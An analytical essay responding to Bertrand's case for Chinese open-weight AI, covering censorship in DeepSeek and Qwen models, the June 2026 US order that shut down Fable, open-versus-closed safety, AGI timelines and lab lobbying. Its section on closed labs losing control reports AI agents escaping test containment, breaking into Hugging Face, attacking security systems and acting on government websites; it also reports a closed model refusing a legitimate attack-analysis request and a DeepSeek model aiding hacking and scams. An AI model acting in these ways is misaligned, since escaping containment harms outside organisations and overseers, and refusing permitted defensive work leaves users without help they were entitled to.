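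American companies use Chinese models too. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, according to Albergotti's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (2026).

China gets more influence from some of these users than from others. A South African company that rents DeepSeek from Huawei depends on Huawei and might hesitate to offend it. A company that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers doesn't depend on anyone in China, at least until it wants the next version. This freedom makes open weights attractive, but it also removes much of China's leverage over the people who use them.

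### Does use bring goodwill?

People can use a product without liking the country it comes from, and neither the businesses wary of Chinese models nor the users abroad who adopt them seem especially fond of Beijing. Cursor drew criticism when the public learned that it had used Kimi. The head of an American AI company told Albergotti that banks and other regulated businesses hesitate to use models based on Chinese ones, partly because they fear that inherited censorship could skew the answers. By contrast, ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that users abroad have adopted the models despite the censorship.

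Opinion surveys don't show whether free Chinese models have improved views of China. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that views of China had become more favourable in most of the 25 countries it polled. But Pew asked about China in general, and the improvement came as Trump was starting a trade war with much of the world. A survey would have to compare users of Chinese models with similar non-users to show that the models made a difference.

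Chinese leaders hope for goodwill. President Xi used a speech at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai to present China as the champion of open AI for all humanity, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA thought the message would appeal to many countries because the American alternative meant paying for someone else's computing power and accepting that the US government could change the terms at any time, as it had just done.

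### When Washington switched off Fable

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

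The letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that it was restoring Fable worldwide.

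The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, but it illustrated Bertrand's argument. In April he had imagined a United States that classified the dynamo in 1890 and let only friendly countries have the light bulb. This order applied to friendly countries too. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Gordon that no government had before ordered a developer to restrict a model by nationality. He expected governments to look at alternatives, including "capable Chinese open-source models" and those of the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the next trading day, when it also released a new model. The company said that frontier AI shouldn't "be subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Low prices had long been the main selling point of Chinese models, but Thorbecke (2026), in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese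 open-source AI*, writes that Chinese labs could now claim to be more reliable as well.

That claim holds for a model somebody has already downloaded, but not for DeepSeek's own app and API, which the Chinese government could shut down as quickly as Washington shut down Fable. It doesn't hold for future versions either. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that Beijing might restrict open releases after an accident or a security scare.

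The episode also complicates Bertrand's claim that American labs work "hand-in-glove" with the state. Anthropic publicly opposed the order and called it a misunderstanding, but it later agreed to let federal authorities test its new models before release, which brought the two closer. It made little difference to foreign customers who was to blame.

### Why do Chinese companies give models away?

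Bertrand treats DeepSeek's openness as an expression of how China sees technology, and some people at DeepSeek do talk that way. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote in September 2026 that the best AI should reach everyone "in an open and cheap way", and that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open-sourcing "more of a cultural behaviour than a business one" in an interview quoted in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* (University of Technology Sydney). The Reuters report *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (Fidelity) adds his remark that a company which does this "will have soft power", though he was talking about soft power for a company rather than for China.

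Chinese labs also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. A company that is behind its rivals can't charge much for its models, but it can get a lot of free publicity by giving them away. According to *China's Structural Advantage in Open Source AI*, openness may have begun as "a defensive business decision" and later helped the labs attract researchers and outside developers. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Z.ai also lack large cloud businesses, so they benefit when other companies supply the computers to run their models. This fits Kyle Chan's commercial explanation of open releases.

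Chinese companies began releasing open models before the state backed the practice. *Chinese Open Source* describes a movement that grew without direction from the top, while officials went from ambivalence and occasional hostility to full support. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state help before its V3 model made it famous. Beijing now encourages open models and contrasts them with American export controls in its diplomacy.

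Chinese companies that have less need of publicity offer a test of these motives. ByteDance, whose Doubao app passed 100 million daily users in December 2025, has a "relatively low-profile open-source presence", according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest defenders of closed models until competition from free ones pushed the company to publish its Ernie 4.5 weights in June 2025. Alibaba held back Qwen 3.7 Max but published its successor, 3.8 Max. These companies seem to decide whether to publish each model according to what suits their business.

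American companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, have also published weights, and Daniels and Dohmen point out that the US government's AI action plan, like China's, calls for open models. But the best Chinese models are usually open, while the best American ones are closed. That difference doesn't show that China wants to share AI and the US wants to hoard it, although it does benefit people who want to own the models they use.

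### Can anyone remove the censorship?

Bertrand answers complaints about Chinese censorship by saying that anyone can retune a downloaded model. He is right, but his answer wrongly implies that the censorship is confined to DeepSeek's website.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 English questions that DeepSeek's R1 censored and American models answered. They found that R1 kept censoring when people ran it privately, so the behaviour had to be in the weights. R1 usually skipped its step-by-step reasoning and went straight to a stock reply. Only 2.7% of these replies were refusals, and the rest gave a standard pro-China answer, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. These percentages don't measure how often R1 censors, since the researchers kept only the questions that it censored.

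*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) found something similar inside a small Qwen model. It identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular Communist Party positions. When the researchers strengthened these patterns and asked the model "What's on your mind?", it produced party views without any political prompt.

Another test is more favorable to Bertrand. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon did not. The host's settings may explain the difference. R1's censored replies come without reasoning, so a host that makes the model reason first might get franker answers. Naseh and colleagues also chose questions that they knew would trigger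 censorship, which makes censorship look more common than it would in ordinary use.

Developers have had some success in removing R1's censorship. The American search company Perplexity retrained the model and released it as R1 1776, which answers more freely without performing worse overall, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Other researchers have edited the weights most closely associated with censorship, and report that the model then answers political questions and keeps most of its ability. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that the censorship can be removed, but not easily. It adds that outsiders can work this out only because R1's weights are public. With a closed model, they can't tell what the developer trained in and what it filters out afterwards, which is a good argument for Bertrand's side.

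It is less clear whether censorship spreads to new models that learn from a Chinese one. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), summarising work by Naseh and colleagues, reports that censorship passed from R1 to models distilled from it. Yet a small distilled version that Fortune (2025) tried on a laptop answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the suppression of Uyghurs. In July 2026 the American company CTGT trained a model on answers from DeepSeek's V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 sensitive questions, each paired with a similar one that didn't mention China. V4 Flash claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT sells distilled models and tested only one pair of models, as Albergotti notes. It also built the new model for finance, so the result may not apply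 to a model that copies DeepSeek's answers about politics.

Bertrand's remedy also requires users to notice that something is wrong, and this may be getting harder. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, tested nine small open-weight models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 politically sensitive images and written questions about some of the same subjects. The Chinese models presented the Chinese government's version of events 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which AI system judged the answers. Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such an answer, and raised them in the American and French models too.

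Across four generations of Qwen, refusals became rarer while answers that followed the official line became more common. The four models differ in size, and the newest has a different design, so Alibaba may not have intended the change. But it affects users either way. Someone who asks about a photograph from Tiananmen Square and gets a refusal knows that the model is withholding something, but someone who gets a fluent description that leaves out the massacre may never think of retuning the model.

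## Are open models safer than closed ones, as he argues?

Bertrand's safety argument is strongest on the concentration of power, because closed models do leave a few companies in charge of a technology that will affect everyone. But he has said almost nothing about what criminals can do with published weights, and progress since April 2026 has made some of his reasons for thinking AGI is far off outdated.

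In January 2025, a Breaking Points host asked Bertrand whether safety could justify keeping AI closed, citing lost jobs and the possibility that superintelligent machines might not want to keep humans around. According to GoTranscript's transcript, Bertrand accepted that AI has risks but saw "more drawbacks with the closed model" because it lets billionaires make all the decisions. He felt "more reassured" by the idea that anyone could have a say in how AI develops. He didn't explain how openness would help with a machine that nobody controls, or with a person who downloads a model to hurt people.

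### Does a download give everyone a say?

Someone who downloads DeepSeek's V4 can decide how that copy behaves, but has no say in what DeepSeek trains next or whether it publishes the result. DeepSeek, which began as a hedge fund's side project, still makes those decisions, so its users depend on a few rich people's judgement about how AI develops.

Some licences also limit what large companies can do. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models, and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison (2026) credits Moonshot for calling K3 "open weight" and never "open source". He also found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price. This limits Moonshot's power over its customers, because any it cut off could move to another host. Fable's customers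 had no other host in June, when the US government's order took the model offline.

Open weights therefore give many more people control over how they use AI than over how it develops. Bertrand is right that this protects users from the companies, but it does not protect them from other users.

### What can criminals do with open weights?

Bertrand finds it reassuring that anyone can retune a downloaded model, but people can also retune it to remove its refusals to help with crime. In a post for Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei wrote that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. A closed lab can at least ban an account or fix a weakness for everyone at once.

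Some Chinese models have few safeguards to remove. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, reports that CAISI, the US testing body, asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams. The model complied with every request, including ones about hijacking webcams and running romance frauds. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them.

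The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that open models take six to seven months to catch up with closed ones at hacking. Defenders have about that long to prepare before anyone can download a new hacking ability, provided the closed labs let them use it first. That may be enough time to repair software. Amodei is more worried about biology, where he thinks a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years. He thinks testing should settle whether this concern is justified, and he doesn't claim that today's open models can do it.

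Openness can help defenders too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff asked a closed American model to analyse the attack. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*, the model refused because its safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own computers, and it completed the analysis. This is a single case, but it illustrates Bertrand's complaint that users can do nothing about restrictions that a closed lab builds in.

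### When closed labs lost control of their agents

The attack on Hugging Face came from a closed lab testing its own models. It exposed flaws in the controls meant to contain a frontier model during testing. Anthropic later said that its own models had reached the open internet and attacked the security systems of three organisations. According to Just Security, both companies discovered the incidents only days or weeks later.

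Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These failures support Bertrand's objection to companies developing AI "secretly out of our hands". Even if a company keeps a model's weights private so that outsiders can't copy it, the model can still attack them. Publishing the weights wouldn't have helped, though. Anyone who runs an open-weight agent carelessly could cause the same kind of accident, and no single company could then cut off every copy's internet access. The incidents also make Bertrand's dismissal of the labs' warnings about losing control of AI harder to justify.

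### How far away is AGI?

Bertrand writes in his April 2026 essay that permanent American dominance through AGI has "no chance of happening anytime soon", mainly because he thinks AGI itself isn't close. He says AI can't reliably do what "a competent six-year-old" can, and that it invents facts, loses track of long conversations and can't be trusted to multiply two four-digit numbers. He invites doubters to try changing a flight through an airline's chatbot.

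The comparison with a six-year-old was fair for some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) describes 85 visual problems, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. Three people solved 96.1% of them on average. GPT-5.5, one of the models Bertrand mentions, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%.

In later tests, models also often misread what they saw. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers to visual puzzles by cause and attributes 53% of them to perception but only 5% to abstract reasoning. For 16% of the 2,876 visual questions in *HumanSightBench* (2026), none of the eight models tested gave a correct answer in three attempts, though that was before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra. People aren't always better, however. In *FlowBench* (2026), they correctly answered 71.3% of questions about whether, or how many, objects were near one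 another, while GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6%. That comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions.

Bertrand's example about multiplication is now his most outdated. A model that makes mistakes in four-digit multiplication can use a calculator, and OpenAI's models have since solved research problems in mathematics. In May 2026, a month after his essay, one of them disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in the proof-checking language Lean.

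Forecasters who expect very capable AI soon often cite a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures the software engineering tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many people share the results as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

Bertrand could object that software is only one kind of work. Epoch AI found that AI progress has clearly accelerated, apparently since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

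Airline chatbots are weaker evidence. Bertrand says they all run on frontier AI, but Axios reported in July that businesses were moving customer service to cheaper models. A chatbot may also fail to change a booking because the airline hasn't given it permission.

None of this proves that AGI is close, and Bertrand may still be right that nobody will gain permanent dominance from it. A China analyst published by the Lowy Institute is also sceptical of a decisive advantage, because Chinese developers are behind American ones "but not by years". However, the faster AI improves, the more a lead of a few months is worth, and such a lead could matter a great deal at a decisive moment.

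Some people at DeepSeek seem to expect more from AI than Bertrand does. Liu Shengyu, the researcher who doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share AI, specialises in the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Zhang quotes him predicting in September that AI would probably match him at this work within six months or a year. Liu wants open models because he expects AI to become extremely powerful, whereas Bertrand wants them partly because he thinks it will become an ordinary utility.

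### Did the labs invent the race?

Bertrand calls the labs' lobbying "the main risk in AI right now", ahead of superintelligence. He accuses OpenAI, Anthropic, Palantir and their allies of regulatory capture, or bending government policy to serve their industry, by persuading Washington that it is in a race with China. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI and Anthropic, made a related charge in June. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reports his view that the two American companies are practising "marketing of fear" and want regulation to stop competitors from catching up.

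Research on the story of a US-China AI race gives Bertrand considerable support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a forthcoming paper, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan. Yet China's most comprehensive AI strategy doesn't mention AGI at all, and its top planning body compares AI to electricity, as Bertrand does.

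But the labs didn't start the story about China. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which alarmed American defence circles. Companies have also used the story for different purposes, which Bertrand treats as one. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used it against people worried about dangerous AI. The firm paid for a campaign against a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, arguing that the bill would help China.

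The idea that the United States and China are in an AI race doesn't depend on AGI either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", yet the administration still wants to win, which for Krishnan's colleagues means getting the world to use American technology. The article's main complaint is that talk of a race stops the two countries from cooperating on the risks of advanced AI, risks that Bertrand plays down. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close links to Anthropic.

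A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. Warnings can also hurt a company's business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times analysis that found Anthropic wrote about risk and regulation about eight times as often as OpenAI. Critics said this helped bring about the June order that shut down Fable. Employees have raised concerns as well as executives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help them slow the pace of AI progress.

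Zhang argues that Chinese analysts look to balance sheets to explain what American companies do, and therefore often miss how sincerely some Americans believe what they say. Bertrand makes the same mistake when he treats the labs' fears as a way to protect their valuations. Amodei could sincerely believe his opinions about AI even if they are wrong and he profits from them.

### The July 2026 dispute over Kimi K3

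In July 2026 the companies that Bertrand accuses of acting together took different sides. On 22 July, after K3's debut, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two labs shared a position at odds with advocates of open models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, said closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Two days later 77 organisations signed the letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but joined later. Palantir also signed, according to Revell's *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp* (2026).

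So two of the three companies Bertrand names as leading the lobbying operation publicly supported open weights. One of the government's own advisers was also accusing the labs of trying to capture it, which would be odd if they had really done so. The other side had commercial motives too. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to people who run open models.

Anthropic was the main holdout. Amodei denied wanting a ban, and in his Anthropic post he agreed that open weights strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than America's, and he said whether the weights were open was "irrelevant" to that danger. He therefore wanted to keep advanced chips from China and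 stop large-scale distillation. His real disagreement with Bertrand is over whether the United States should try to stay ahead, which Bertrand objects to and Amodei would want even if every lab published its weights.

Critics didn't accept Amodei's distinction between a ban and narrower controls. In *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". Just Security suggested that a crackdown on distillation would let officials use unproven accusations to shut out Chinese models while sparing American and European ones.

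Amodei also called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and his critics were closer to him on this. *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control as a condition of entering the American market. It points out that China already makes developers submit models before offering them to the public, though mainly to control their content. The tougher *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes publishing test results, turning them into standards and then using Commerce Department powers to bar American companies from hosting some Chinese models. It also calls for tighter chip controls to "degrade" China's AI developers, the kind of policy Bertrand attacks.

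Both articles oppose an immediate ban, the second on the practical ground that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded. Tests carried out after release have the same problem, because a regulator could order hosting companies to drop a dangerous model but couldn't erase private copies. The tests would have to come before release, and Amodei accepts that they would need China's cooperation to work worldwide.

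Bertrand could support such tests without giving up his principles, as long as they applied equally to closed models and didn't become too expensive for small developers. Amodei welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

### Chinese philosophers of AI

After discussing who should own AI, Bertrand's October 2026 essay considers what AI might do to people. He argues that Westerners find it frightening largely because they think intelligence is what makes them human. Confucian thinkers, he says, instead put *ren* at the centre, a word that means both benevolence and humaneness. A machine cleverer than people would then be less of a threat to how they see themselves. That may explain some of the anxiety, but the fear of an AI-assisted cyberattack doesn't depend on a view of what makes people human.

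The views of the philosophers Bertrand introduces don't add up to a case for open models. Zhao Tingyang, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, objects to giving AI human values. His objection challenges a central aim of Western safety research, but it rests on the assumption that AI could be extremely dangerous. He also warns that people can at least fight AI's bad effects, while humanity "may die of all the good things AI creates". If Zhao is right, the wide diffusion that Bertrand recommended in April could be dangerous.

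Liu Yongmou of Renmin University worries about people becoming like machines. Bertrand traces this fear to the *Zhuangzi*, a Taoist classic in which an old gardener refuses a labour-saving device because people who use machines acquire a "machine-heart", a mind that schemes and calculates. The gardener would have had the same objection to a device that was free and that he could modify.

Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants almost the reverse, "to set a heart for machines". In Chinese the heart is where people think and tell right from wrong as well as feel, so his ambition seems close to what Zhao warns against. According to Transformer, Zhu doubts that making language models bigger will produce AGI, and thinks AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. But he is trying to build it, and he has no American lab's valuation to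 protect.
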